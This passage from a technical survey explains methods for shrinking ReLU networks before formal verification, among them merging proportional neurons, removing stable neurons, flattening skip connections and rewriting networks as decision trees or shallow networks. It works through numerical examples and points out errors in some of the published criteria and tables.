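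Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2024), in *Compressing neural networks via formal methods*, connect this rule to lumpability, a technique for shrinking Markov chains, which are random processes that move between states, here at fixed rates. Under exact lumpability, states can share a group if the total rate arriving from each group is the same for every member. An analyst can then treat each group as a single state and still get exact results. Ressi and colleagues treat neurons as states and weights as rates, and let the totals and biases of two neurons differ by a common positive factor. They credit Prabhakar (2022) with the version without this factor. The method uses only the weights, so it needs neither data nor retraining.

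Grouping finds redundancy that comparing individual weights would miss. Suppose r₁ and r₂ always have the same value r. The weights in ReLU(3r₁ + r₂) and ReLU(2r₁ + 2r₂) are not proportional, but the group's total weight is 4 in both, so both equal ReLU(4r).

However, the published criterion fails when it combines grouping with factors other than 1, because it adds up the weights from a group as if all its members had the same value. Take p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(2x), followed by s = ReLU(p), t = ReLU(q) and the output s + t. Since q = 2p, p and q form a group. Both s and t receive a total weight of 1 from this group, so the criterion accepts them as equal, although t is twice s whenever x is positive. At x = 1, the original network outputs 3, but the reduced network outputs 2 if it keeps s and 4 if it keeps t. To avoid the error, one can merge a single layer, update the weights into the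 next layer, and only then look for proportional neurons there. Ressi and colleagues' proof for merging a single layer covers each of these steps.

They also state that the computation takes time proportional to the number of weights. But the step count they give is higher, because the algorithm compares every pair of neurons in a layer across every group in the previous layer. Two consecutive layers of 1,000 neurons with nothing to merge would require up to a billion steps, compared with a million weights. Scaling the neurons to a standard length and sorting them would put proportional neurons next to each other without comparing every pair.

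A neuron whose weights are a combination of other neurons' weights usually cannot be removed without changing the network's output, because ReLU(z₁ + z₂) equals ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) only when z₁ and z₂ do not have opposite signs. For z₁ = 2 and z₂ = −1, the first expression is 1 and the second is 2.

An experiment by Ressi and colleagues on handwritten digits shows the effect of this condition. They kept 32 of a layer's 128 neurons, overwrote the other 96 with linear combinations of those 32, and retrained the rest of the network. Removing the 96 neurons did not change the output when all the layer's weights were positive, but when the signs were mixed, accuracy fell quickly as they removed neurons. The positive case is favourable because a layer with positive weights and non-negative inputs is almost linear. The team created the redundancy by hand, so the experiments do not measure how often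 it occurs in ordinary trained networks. Exact proportionality should be rare there, because trained weights can take so many values.

### Rewriting layers for a verifier

Many verifiers accept only a plain sequence of linear and ReLU layers. Several common operations can be rewritten exactly in this form, though the result may be larger than the original.

Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's weighted sum z using a mean μ and a spread s. During training these come from the current batch of examples, but in the finished network they are constants. The operation is then γ(z − μ)/s + β, where γ and β are learned numbers. If z = Wx + b, one can fold the whole operation into the linear layer by using

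W′ = γW/s and b′ = γ(b − μ)/s + β.

With W = 8, b = 5, γ = 2, μ = 3, s = 4 and β = 1, the new weight is 4 and the new bias is 2. For x = 1, the original two layers compute z = 13 and then 2 × (13 − 3)/4 + 1 = 6, and the folded layer computes 4 × 1 + 2 = 6. Folding removes a layer and adds no neurons.

A convolution applies the same small filter at every position of its input, so it can be rewritten as a linear layer. For a filter with weights 2 and −1 and four inputs, the layer's matrix has the rows (2, −1, 0, 0), (0, 2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 2, −1). The rewrite adds no neurons, but it stores the two filter weights as twelve matrix entries, half of them zero. For images, the proportion of zeros is far higher.

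Max-pooling outputs the largest value in each small window of its input. Zhong and colleagues give the identity that turns it into ReLUs:

max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y.

The larger of x and y equals ReLU(x − y) + y, which gives 2 + 3 for 5 and 3, and 0 + 5 for 3 and 5. For a window of four values, the network takes the larger of each pair and then the larger of the two results, which requires two ReLU layers. Each comparison needs one neuron for the difference and at least one more to carry y through the same layer. If the inputs come from a ReLU, they are never negative, so one neuron is enough to carry y because ReLU(y) = y. The window then needs six neurons, of which only the three that compute differences can be unstable.

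The same identity can turn a compound property into extra neurons at the end of the network. The first section combined a list of alternatives by adding ReLUs. For conditions that must hold together, one can use the minimum, min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q), which is positive exactly when both p and q are. Suppose a violation occurs if class 2 scores higher than class 1, or if classes 3 and 4 both do. A violation then occurs exactly when

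max(y₂ − y₁, min(y₃ − y₁, y₄ − y₁)) > 0.

For the scores 5, 4, 7 and 6, this is max(−1, min(2, 1)) = 1, so the property fails. Each level of nesting adds a ReLU layer. If the property also mentions an input, as in "the output never exceeds x₁", the network has to carry x₁ through all its layers.

### Flattening skip connections

Residual networks have skip connections, which pass a value around one or more layers and add it back later. A verifier that expects each layer to read only the one before cannot accept them. Zhong and colleagues convert such networks into plain sequences in four steps:

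1. They express every linear operation, including additions and concatenations, as a sum of linear maps that may read from different layers.
2. They multiply consecutive linear maps together and combine maps that read from the same layer.
3. Starting from the output, they find the last sum that reads from more than one layer and place all the values it needs side by side in one wider ReLU layer.
4. They repeat the second and third steps towards the input. Each round leaves fewer ReLU layers before the last remaining sum, so the process ends.

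The third step requires values from the skip connection to pass through a ReLU unchanged. Consider the block y = 2ReLU(3r − 4) + r. One way to carry r is to split it into its positive and negative parts, since r = ReLU(r) − ReLU(−r) for every r. The block becomes

y = 2ReLU(3r − 4) + ReLU(r) − ReLU(−r).

This version is equivalent everywhere, but it needs two extra neurons, and both are unstable if r can change sign. It can also loosen the verifier's bounds. For example, if r lies between −1 and 1, CROWN's linear bounds on the two ReLUs allow the carried value to reach ½ at r = 0, where its true value is 0.

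Zhong and colleagues instead add a bias large enough to keep the neuron on, and subtract it in the next layer. If r is never below −5, the block becomes

y = 2ReLU(3r − 4) + ReLU(r + 5) − 5.

For r = 2, the original gives 4 + 2 = 6 and the new version gives 4 + 7 − 5 = 6. This device needs one extra neuron, which is stable and which bound propagation can treat exactly. The lower limit can come from any sound bound, however loose, since the next layer subtracts the same bias. (A very large bias may increase rounding errors, which a later section covers.)

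The new network is equivalent to the original only on a region of the input space. For r = −6, the original block outputs −6 and the rewritten one −5. Zhong and colleagues accordingly claim equivalence for the given input space. To verify a larger region, a user has to recompute the bias or check that the old one is still large enough. However, if the skip connection starts directly after a ReLU, as in their example residual block, the rewrite holds for every input, because the connection's values are never negative and pass through the next ReLU without a bias.

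To carry w values past k ReLU layers, the added-bias method needs wk extra neurons, and the method that splits each value into positive and negative parts needs 2wk. If a skip connection carries 16 feature maps of 32 × 32 values, or 16,384 numbers, past one ReLU layer, the first method adds 16,384 neurons and the second adds 32,768.

The matrices grow much more. Suppose a convolution with 3 × 3 filters turns those 16 maps into 16 new ones, using 2,304 filter weights. After flattening with the added bias, a single matrix has to both compute the convolution and copy the old values. It has 32,768 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 537 million entries, of which fewer than 0.5% are nonzero. Stored in full with 32-bit numbers, it takes about 2.1 gigabytes. A verifier that stores only the nonzero entries avoids most of this memory use, and Zhong and colleagues modified the verifier PRIMA to do so.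 They note that without this change, converting convolutions into fully connected layers can slow the computation, offsetting part of the gain from removing stable neurons afterwards.

The rewrite let existing tools analyse more networks. PRIMA crashed on a residual digit classifier with 71,650 ReLU neurons but could analyse the rewritten version. It proved only one of 31 robustness properties. VeriNet, another verifier, did not support two of the convolutional digit classifiers. On the rewritten versions, it proved 12 of 31 properties for one and 6 of 29 for the other. These versions also had their stable neurons removed, so the numbers of proofs reflect both changes.

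The same query can also lead to different subproblems on the rewritten network, and take more or less time, because both α,β-CROWN and VeriNet use the network's structure to decide how to split a query into cases. The method cannot handle layers that multiply two computed values. The product is not piecewise linear, so no network of linear and ReLU layers can reproduce it exactly for every input.

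## Removing neurons that never switch on a given set of inputs

Rewrites that are exact for every possible input rarely make a trained network much smaller. Restricting the inputs allows more rewrites. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, the sum inside the neuron y = ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2, so the neuron is always on and y = x + 1. Replacing the neuron with x + 1 is exact on this interval but wrong for x below −1. At x = −2, the original outputs 0 and the replacement outputs −1. Similarly, ReLU(x − 2) is always off on the interval, so deleting it changes nothing there, although it outputs 1 at x = 3.

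A verification query concerns a stated region of inputs, so a network that is equivalent to the original on that region is enough to answer it. It is difficult to determine which neurons are stable on that region.

### Deleting, merging and collapsing

Kumar and colleagues give an algorithm that works through the layers from input to output. To determine whether each neuron is stable on the region, it solves two mixed-integer programs that find the largest and smallest values of the neuron's weighted sum. When the solver fails to finish, the algorithm uses a looser but still valid limit from a relaxed problem, in which the 0-or-1 variables may take any value from 0 to 1.

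The algorithm deletes always-off neurons, which contribute nothing. An always-on neuron does contribute, so the algorithm removes it only if its weights are a linear combination of the weights of other always-on neurons in the layer. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and a layer contains

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + 2), h₃ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + 5).

All three neurons are always on, so h₃ = 2(h₁ − 1) + (h₂ − 2) + 5 = 2h₁ + h₂ + 1. If a neuron in the next layer uses h₁ − h₂ + 3h₃, it can use 7h₁ + 2h₂ + 3 instead. At the input (1, 1), both expressions equal 23. The previous section showed that such combinations usually fail, because the ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. They work here because an always-on ReLU returns its input unchanged.

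If all the neurons left in a layer are always on, the layer is affine. The algorithm then removes it and connects its neighbours directly, using

W₂(W₁v + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)v + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

If every neuron in a layer is off for all inputs in the region, no information from the input passes through the layer, so the network's output is constant on the region. Running the network on any one input from the region gives that constant.

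Kumar and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 to 500 neurons. They were trained with a penalty on large weights and on adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause mistakes. More than 40% of the hidden neurons were always off, and this share changed little with width.

They also varied the size of the region for a network with four hidden layers of five neurons each. Every pixel could range from 0 (black) up to a chosen limit:

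| Upper limit on each pixel | Always off | Always on | Unstable | Activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 64 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 17 | 458 |

When pixel values are limited to 0.001 or less, the network reduces to one affine function. With the full pixel range, only three of its 20 neurons are stable. These counts come from one very small network and from boxes that start at the all-black image, so they illustrate the trend but cannot be used to predict how fast stability disappears for other networks or boxes.

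### Finding all the stable neurons at once

Solving two mixed-integer programs per neuron takes a lot of time, especially in later layers, where each program has to describe all the layers before it. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, reduced this time with an algorithm called LEO, which stops each program as soon as the answer is clear. The solver doesn't need the exact maximum of a neuron's sum, because an upper limit below zero proves that the neuron is always off, and a single input that gives a positive sum proves that it isn't.

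LEO took about 28 seconds on MNIST networks with two layers of 25 neurons, and between 385 and 456 seconds on networks with two layers of 100. The savings depended on training. Networks trained without a penalty on the weights had no stable neurons at all. For two layers of 100, a small penalty raised accuracy from 98.00% to 98.14% and let LEO remove 15% of the neurons. A penalty five times as large let it remove 31%, but accuracy fell to 97.14%. (A later section returns to training for stability.)

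All of these savings came from always-off neurons. With the larger penalty, the second layer also had about 58 always-on neurons on average, but LEO could not merge them. After the deletions, the first layer still passed on about 63 values, so the weight vectors of 58 neurons could easily be linearly independent.

Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, replaced the separate programs with a single search. Proving that a neuron is stable means covering every input, but two inputs are enough to prove it unstable, one that switches it on and one that switches it off. Their algorithm, ISA, therefore tries to rule out as many neurons as possible:

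1. It runs the training images through the network and lists the neurons that were never on (P) and those that were never off (Q).
2. It uses a mixed-integer program to search for a valid input that puts as many listed neurons as possible into the state not yet seen. If zᵢ is 1 when neuron i is on and 0 when it is off, the program maximises the sum of zᵢ over P plus the sum of 1 − zᵢ over Q.
3. Each time the solver finds an input with a positive total, ISA removes the neurons that switched from the lists.
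4. When the solver proves that the maximum is 0, every neuron still in P is always off and every neuron still in Q is always on.

Each neuron is on at most one list, so a network with N neurons needs at most N + 1 rounds. In practice, ISA calls the solver only once and updates the lists while it runs. To find useful inputs quickly, ISA also runs inputs from the solver's relaxed problems through the network.

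ISA was faster than the 2020 method by a median factor of 83 on MNIST and 183 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the advantage grew as networks got wider. This speed let Serra and colleagues analyse networks with five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800, although many runs on the largest ones exceeded the three-hour limit. Their compression algorithm, LEO++, then makes all the changes to a layer at once instead of one neuron at a time. On sufficiently large MNIST networks trained with a penalty that left accuracy unchanged, LEO++ removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections.

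Training images alone are not enough to identify stable neurons. In the MNIST networks, about 32% of neurons never changed state across the training images, but about 1.2% of those neurons did so on the separate test images. Removing all the neurons that seemed stable on the training images might be acceptable in a phone app, but a proof about the resulting network would not apply to the original.

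The input region can have constraints beyond a range for each input. Serra and colleagues also required the pixel values to add up to between 15 and 320, the range found in real digits, instead of between 0 and 784. This shortened the analysis in about 70% of the cases that finished in time. The resulting network is equivalent to the original only for images that satisfy the extra constraint.

These experiments use all valid images as the input region, so one reduction can be reused for every later query on the same network, which may justify a long computation. A robustness query covers a much smaller box, on which more neurons are stable. But a reduction for that box may be useful for only one query, so computing it has to take much less time than the query itself.

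### Why approximate bounds are enough

An exact test for stability cannot be fast on every network unless verification is too, because a verification query can be turned into a stability test. The small network from the earlier sections computes y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). To check whether y ≤ 1.05 on the box where x₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.5, we can add the neuron ReLU(y − 1.05) after the output and test whether it is stable. The new neuron is off at (0.2, 0.1), where y is 0.3, so it is stable exactly when it is off everywhere on the box, which means that y never exceeds 1.05 there. Zhong and colleagues use this kind of construction in the NP-hardness proof mentioned in the previous section.

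Bound propagation avoids the difficulty because it identifies only some of the stable neurons. In the example, y never exceeds 1 on the box, so the added neuron is always off. But interval bounds show only that y ≤ 1.1, so a reduction based on them would keep the neuron. The reduced network would be larger than necessary but still equivalent to the original on the box. CROWN with a slope of ½ gives y ≤ 1, which shows that the neuron is always off.

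Zhong and colleagues use CROWN for this step, but they also tried α-CROWN, which computes tighter bounds. On a convolutional digit classifier with 48,064 ReLU neurons, switching to α-CROWN lowered the average size of the reduced networks from 3,251 to 3,230 neurons and raised the average reduction time from 0.32 to 5.03 seconds. Tighter bounds made more difference on a fully connected network with six layers of 256 neurons, where the average size fell from 992 to 901 neurons.

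A bound that relies on a case split justifies removing a neuron only within that case, not from the whole network. Suppose y = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, and the property to verify is y ≤ 0.5. Branch and bound may create a subproblem in which x ≤ 0, so the neuron is always off there. Removing the neuron from the whole network would make the output always 0, which satisfies the property, but the original network outputs 1 at x = 1. Zhong and colleagues therefore exclude methods such as β-CROWN, which add split conditions, when they look for stable neurons.

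### Reducing a network before each query

Removing always-on neurons can create a new problem, as an example from Zhong and colleagues shows. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the network has five hidden neurons and two outputs. CROWN finds that one hidden neuron is always off and three are always on. Call the values of the always-on neurons a, b and c, and the value of the remaining, unstable neuron u. The outputs are

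y₁ = −a + b + c − u and y₂ = a + b + c + u.

Here a = x₁ + x₂ + 3 and b + c = 2x₁ + 4. Substituting these gives

y₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 − u and y₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 + u.

The always-on neurons are gone, but the outputs now read directly from the inputs, which creates a skip connection. To keep a plain sequence of layers, Zhong and colleagues put two new neurons in the hidden layer, one for each output:

m₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 and m₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 7.

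The value of m₂ lies between 3 and 11, so it passes through a ReLU unchanged. The value of m₁ can fall to −1, so they use the added-bias device from the previous section, which adds 1 before the ReLU and subtracts it afterwards. The outputs become

y₁ = ReLU(m₁ + 1) − 1 − u and y₂ = ReLU(m₂) + u.

The hidden layer now has three neurons instead of five.

This method replaces any number of always-on neurons in a layer with as many neurons as the next layer has. It starts at the last hidden layer because the next layer, the output, usually has few neurons. Suppose the last hidden layer has 300 neurons that are always off, 150 that are always on and 50 that are unstable, and the network has ten outputs. The method removes the always-off neurons, keeps the unstable ones and replaces the always-on ones with ten neurons, which leaves 60. The layer before it then needs at most 60 neurons to replace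 its own always-on ones. LEO would have kept all 150 always-on neurons if their weights were linearly independent.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 12 image classifiers with between 1,536 and 286,820 ReLU neurons, using about 30 robustness queries for each. They left out queries with known counterexamples. On average, the reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLU neurons than the originals, and in the best case 95 times fewer.

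With a limit of 300 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN proved 335 of the 359 properties on the original networks and 346 on the reduced ones. The 11 additional proofs cut the number of timeouts from 24 to 13. On queries that it finished both ways, it ran 1.52 times as fast on average. The gains varied widely:

| Network | ReLU neurons | After reduction (average) | Speed-up of α,β-CROWN | Properties proved, before and after |
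|---|---|---|---|---|
| M_256x6 (digits, fully connected) | 1,536 | 992 | 1.12 | 29 and 29 of 30 |
| C_WideKW (CIFAR-10, convolutional) | 6,244 | 567 | 1.14 | 31 and 31 of 32 |
| M_ConvBig (digits, convolutional) | 48,064 | 3,251 | 1.66 | 26 and 28 of 29 |
| C_100_Med (CIFAR-100, residual) | 55,460 | 2,395 | 2.46 | 20 and 21 of 24 |
| C_100_Large (CIFAR-100, residual) | 286,820 | 7,207 | 2.52 | 21 and 22 of 24 |

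M_256x6 gained the least. Almost two thirds of its neurons remained, and none of the three verifiers that Zhong and colleagues tested proved an additional property for it. A large reduction did not guarantee a large speed-up. C_WideKW shrank by a factor of 11, but α,β-CROWN ran only 1.14 times as fast on it.

### Whether removal helps if the verifier already knows which neurons are stable

Verifiers already treat stable neurons as linear, so these neurons add no case splits and no error to linear bounds. Serra and colleagues (2020) cite work that made verification easier by training for more stable neurons, without removing any. Removing stable neurons leaves the unstable ones in place, so it doesn't reduce the number of cases they can produce.

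A stable neuron still takes up space in the weight matrices, and the verifier processes it every time it computes bounds, which branch and bound may repeat for thousands of subproblems. How much faster removal makes verification depends on the verifier. Zhong and colleagues point out that PRIMA relies on a method whose running time grows with the cube of the layer width, so halving every layer could make that part up to eight times as fast. They expect a smaller benefit in α,β-CROWN, because the number of constraints on the output stays the same and each one just involves fewer neurons.

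The results broadly support this reply. PRIMA proved 61 properties on the original networks and 98 on the reduced ones. Of the 37 additional proofs, 21 were for the two CIFAR-100 networks, where PRIMA had timed out on every query before the reduction. On another network, PRIMA took longer on average after the reduction but proved 14 properties instead of 5, because it no longer stopped at the first wrong label it failed to rule out in time.

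VeriNet's results are weaker evidence. The number of properties it proved rose 25.9%, from 81 to 102, but 18 of the 21 additional proofs were for the two networks that it could not read in their original form. Removing stable neurons and converting convolutions added only three proofs on the networks it already supported, though VeriNet also ran faster on them.

Verifiers that use intervals can also gain accuracy. In the example with five hidden neurons, a lies between 1 and 5, and b + c lies between 2 and 6. Interval arithmetic on these limits gives a range of −3 to 5 for −a + b + c. The merged expression x₁ − x₂ + 1 gives the true range, −1 to 3, because the x₁ and x₂ terms partly cancel before the verifier computes any limits. CROWN's limits do not improve here, because it already cancels these terms when it substitutes back to the inputs.

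### Removing unstable neurons

Unstable neurons cause most of the difficulty, and some of them can also be removed. Early researchers looked only for neurons that are always off. In *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (2019), Gokulanathan and colleagues studied the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each. They used simulations to find neurons that seemed to be always off, then checked each one with the verifier Marabou, with a limit of four hours per query. In one network they could remove 29 neurons, or about 10%, but 519 queries timed out. Marabou could test only whether a neuron's value reached some small positive number, not whether it was ever above zero, so a neuron that passed the test could still have a tiny effect.

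*Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Lahav and Katz, 2021) goes further by replacing a ReLU with a linear function whenever this changes the output little or not at all. Besides stable neurons, it covers three other kinds of neuron.

Some unstable neurons affect the next layer but not the output. The previous section used the example

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1).

The neuron ReLU(x₁) is unstable if x₁ can be positive or negative, but replacing it with x₁ never changes the result, because the outer neuron is off whenever x₁ is negative. Lahav and Katz call such neurons forward-redundant. One way to find them is to copy the network, replace the neuron in the copy, and use a verifier to check whether the two outputs ever differ. Each query involves two networks, so it can be harder than a query about the original.

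For a classifier, it may be enough that the winning class stays the same. Lahav and Katz call a neuron result-preserving redundant if replacing it never changes the class, even if the confidence falls, for example from 80% to 60%. The new network is then top-1 equivalent to the original.

The remaining kind, relaxed redundancy, allows a small error. If a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the best linear replacement is

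uz/(u − l) − lu/(2(u − l)),

and its largest error is −lu/(2(u − l)). This line runs parallel to the one that joins the ReLU's values at l and u, but half as far above the bend at 0, so the error is equally large at l, 0 and u. If l = −1 and u = 1, the error is 0.25. If u is only 0.01, it is about 0.005, so a neuron that is almost always off is almost free to remove.

In the small network, the sum inside the third neuron lies between −0.7 and 0.1 on the box. Replacing the neuron with 0 causes an error of up to 0.1, while the best line reduces this to 0.07/1.6, or about 0.044. The output uses −2 times the neuron, so the output error is at most 0.0875. The other two neurons are always on, and the whole network becomes

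g = 0.75(x₁ + x₂) + 0.1625.

The largest value of g on the box is 0.9875, so f is at most 0.9875 + 0.0875 = 1.075. This proves a limit of 1.1 but not 1.05. Zonotopes gave the same limit of 1.075 in the first section because they enclose the ReLU in a strip around the same line.

The user sets a tolerance for the error at each neuron, so a proof about the new network still needs a bound on the error at the output. Lahav and Katz warn that choosing the best line for each neuron may not minimise the output error.

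Combining these criteria reduced the size of ACAS Xu networks by up to 71% while keeping their outputs within a set tolerance of the originals. This is not directly comparable with the 10% figure from 2019, because the earlier method removed only neurons that appeared to be always off.

### Slicing the input space

More neurons become stable as the input region shrinks, so Lahav and Katz also split the input space into slices and build a separate network for each one. To evaluate an input, a program finds its slice and runs only that slice's network. To verify a property on a larger region, a verifier must prove it for every slice that overlaps the region. This is similar to splitting the input box during verification, except that the small networks remain available for later queries and everyday use.

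In *Network Simplification*, a talk on the same work, Lahav and Katz report splitting the input space of one ACAS Xu network into about 32,000 slices. Across all the slices, 67.3% of neurons were stable. They ran the full set of methods, including the approximate one, on 50 random slices and found that 82.5% of neurons were redundant.

Slicing shortens each evaluation but uses more memory. If about a third of 300 hidden neurons remain in each slice, 32,000 slices contain about three million neurons in total. The number of slices grows quickly with the number of inputs. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and dividing each range into eight gives 32,768 slices. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and dividing each pixel's range in two would give 2⁷⁸⁴ slices. Lahav and Katz do not expect the method to work well on image classifiers, and suggest choosing the slices more carefully or slicing the values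 at a hidden layer instead.

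## Turning a deep network into a shallow one or a list of linear pieces

Taken to its limit, the slicing method of Lahav and Katz gives every linear region its own slice, turning the network into a list of affine functions, each with the conditions under which it applies. Other rewrites produce a network with only two hidden layers or a few more. Many of these rewrites are exact, but the result can be vastly larger than the original.

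### Unrolling a network into a decision tree

A decision tree arranges the list as a series of yes-or-no tests. Consider again the three neurons in

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1).

The first two tests are x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0. Their answers determine the linear condition under which the outer neuron is on:

| x₁ > 0 | x₂ > 0 | The outer neuron is on if | Output when it is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | x₁ − x₂ > 1 | x₁ − x₂ − 1 |
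| yes | no | x₁ > 1 | x₁ − 1 |
| no | yes | never | – |
| no | no | never | – |

The output is 0 when the outer neuron is off. The third test is unnecessary on two branches, so the tree has six leaves instead of eight. In a deeper network, the same step repeats at every layer. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network can be rewritten as a tree of this kind, with one affine function per leaf and the same output for every input.

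With the tree, a verification query over a box becomes one linear program per leaf. The leaves also give the complete set of violations. If the limit in the example is 2, the output exceeds it where x₁ − x₂ > 3 and both inputs are positive, or where x₁ > 3 and x₂ is not positive. Branch and bound splits cases in the same way but stops splitting a case once a bound settles it, so it usually takes less computation for a single query. Building the whole tree makes sense only if it is small and many queries will use it.

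The number of leaves in the equivalent decision tree can double with every neuron in the network. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses this in reverse, training compact networks in place of large trees. It shows that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, which is more than a billion leaves for 30 neurons.

Trained networks usually have far fewer activation patterns than the maximum. Kumar and colleagues counted them in small MNIST classifiers with a mixed-integer program. Each time the solver found a feasible pattern, they added a constraint that excluded it and continued the search. A network with four layers of eight neurons, trained with a penalty on squared weights, had 103,383 of about 4.3 billion possible patterns. Solving one linear program per pattern would still mean over 100,000 programs for a network with only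 32 hidden neurons. Trees are more practical for networks with few inputs, which have fewer regions. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) uses trees to represent controllers, which choose a system's next action from its current state.

### How few layers an exact copy needs

An exact copy can also remain a network and trade depth for width. The number of layers it needs depends on how many layers it takes to find the largest of several numbers. This is because Wang and Sun (2005) proved that every continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs is a sum of terms of the form

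±max(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ₊₁),

where each aᵢ is an affine function of the inputs. One hidden layer can find the larger number in each of many pairs. Comparing the winners in further rounds, as in a knockout tournament, finds the largest of n + 1 numbers in log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up. The output layer then adds the terms. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, credit this bound to Arora and co-authors (2018). They disprove a conjecture that it was the best possible by showing that log₃(n − 1), rounded up, plus one more layer is enough when n is at least 3.

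Their main step is a formula that finds the largest of five numbers with two hidden layers, where a tournament needs three:

max(x₁, …, x₅) = ½(P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄).

Each of the nine terms needs only two rounds of comparisons. For example,

P₁ = max(max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄)).

The first layer computes the three inner maxima, and the second compares one of them with the sum of the other two. For the inputs 5, 1, 3, 2 and 0, the added terms are 10, 6, 8, 7 and 6, and the subtracted terms are 8, 7, 6 and 6. Their sums differ by 10, and half of that is 5, the largest input. Whichever input is largest, all the terms cancel except one that equals twice that input.

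*Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) extends the result to the maximum of 12 numbers. It fixes a large family of two-layer building blocks and solves a linear system in exact fractions for the weights that combine them into the maximum. This lowers the general bound on hidden layers for n inputs to log₆((n + 1)/2), rounded up, plus one. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the bounds of 2018, 2025 and 2026 are 10, 8 and 5 hidden layers. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, they are 3, 3 and 2. Nobody has found a function that needs more than two hidden layers, and the 2026 paper conjectures that two are always enough.

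None of these bounds limits the width to a practical size. The solution for 12 numbers combines 16,536 blocks, each a sum over all 479 million orderings of the inputs. For a general function with n inputs and p different affine pieces, Bakaev and colleagues cite an upper bound on the number of maximum terms that grows like pⁿ⁺¹. With 784 inputs and 458 pieces, pⁿ⁺¹ is 458⁷⁸⁵, which has more than 2,000 digits.

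A shallower network may also be harder to bound. Suppose the five numbers each lie between 0 and 1, and a verifier uses interval arithmetic to bound every maximum. In a tournament, every intermediate result stays between 0 and 1, so the final bounds are 0 and 1, which are exact. In the two-layer formula, each of the nine terms lies between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for how these terms cancel, so the verifier's bounds on the result are −4 and 5.

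### Two hidden layers from a list of activation patterns

Kumar and colleagues give a procedure that turns any ReLU network into one with two hidden layers, but the result has errors near the boundaries between linear regions. The new network computes the output for every activation pattern at once, then suppresses the results for patterns that don't match the input.

A small example shows the steps. Take h = ReLU(x) followed by y = ReLU(h + 1), so that y is x + 1 for positive x and 1 otherwise. If h is on, the output is ReLU(x + 1), and if h is off, it is 1. The first hidden layer computes both values, together with two penalties, ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x). The penalty ReLU(−x) is positive when h is off, which contradicts the pattern "on", and ReLU(x) is positive when h is on. The second hidden layer has one neuron per pattern:

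A = ReLU(ReLU(x + 1) − H·ReLU(−x)) and B = ReLU(1 − H·ReLU(x)),

where H is a large constant. The new output is A + B. With H = 100 and x = 2, A is 3 and B is 0, which gives the correct output of 3. At x = −2, A is 0 and B is 1, which is also correct.

At x = 0 both penalties are zero, so A and B both equal 1 and the new network outputs 2 instead of 1. Such errors occur only within 0.01 of the boundary. Raising H to 1,000 reduces this distance to 0.001, but the output at x = 0 is still 2.

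The new network's output is never below the original's, because the neuron for the correct pattern receives no penalty and no other neuron can contribute a negative amount. The new network is therefore an over-approximation, and the peaks at the boundaries may cause spurious counterexamples. This bound requires the original network's output to be non-negative, as it is in the formulas of Kumar and colleagues, which end with a ReLU. The input region must also be bounded, because otherwise the value that a penalty must cancel may grow without limit, and then no single H is large enough.

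The widths follow from counting patterns. For three hidden layers with a, b and c neurons and m outputs, the new layers have

2a + 2ᵃ·2b + 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ·c and 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ·m

neurons. The first two terms count penalties, two for each neuron under every pattern of the layers before it. The third counts the neurons that compute the last hidden layer's values under every pattern. In a deeper network, each additional layer before the last contributes a penalty term of the same kind. Three hidden layers of five neurons with ten outputs give 10 + 320 + 5,120 = 5,450 neurons in the first layer and 10,240 in the second. For hidden layers of 5, 5, 5, 10 and 10 neurons, the widths are 336,210,250 and 335,544,320, although the original has only 35 hidden neurons.

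Most of these neurons belong to patterns that no input produces. Kumar and colleagues list widths of 5,450 and 10,240 for the full network, and 1,540 and 1,900 after dropping the infeasible patterns. But the smaller widths cannot come from the same network. With ten outputs, 1,900 neurons in the second layer mean 190 feasible patterns, so three hidden layers of five would need at most 10 + 320 + 950 = 1,280 neurons in the first layer, fewer than the 1,540 listed. The smaller widths fit the network with four hidden layers of five from the previous section, which has the same 458 activation patterns as the published entry. Its full widths are 174,410 and 327,680, so the saving is larger than in the published comparison.

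For the network with over 300 million neurons per layer, the paper lists reduced widths of 2,620 and 1,320 and only 354 activation patterns. Its separate list of pattern counts gives 354 for a network with one more layer of ten neurons, which classified only 51% of validation images correctly. Such a low count may therefore not be achievable in a network that works well.

Dropping infeasible patterns also requires a full list of the feasible ones. With that list, a verifier can answer the query exactly by solving one linear program per pattern, without building the shallow network.

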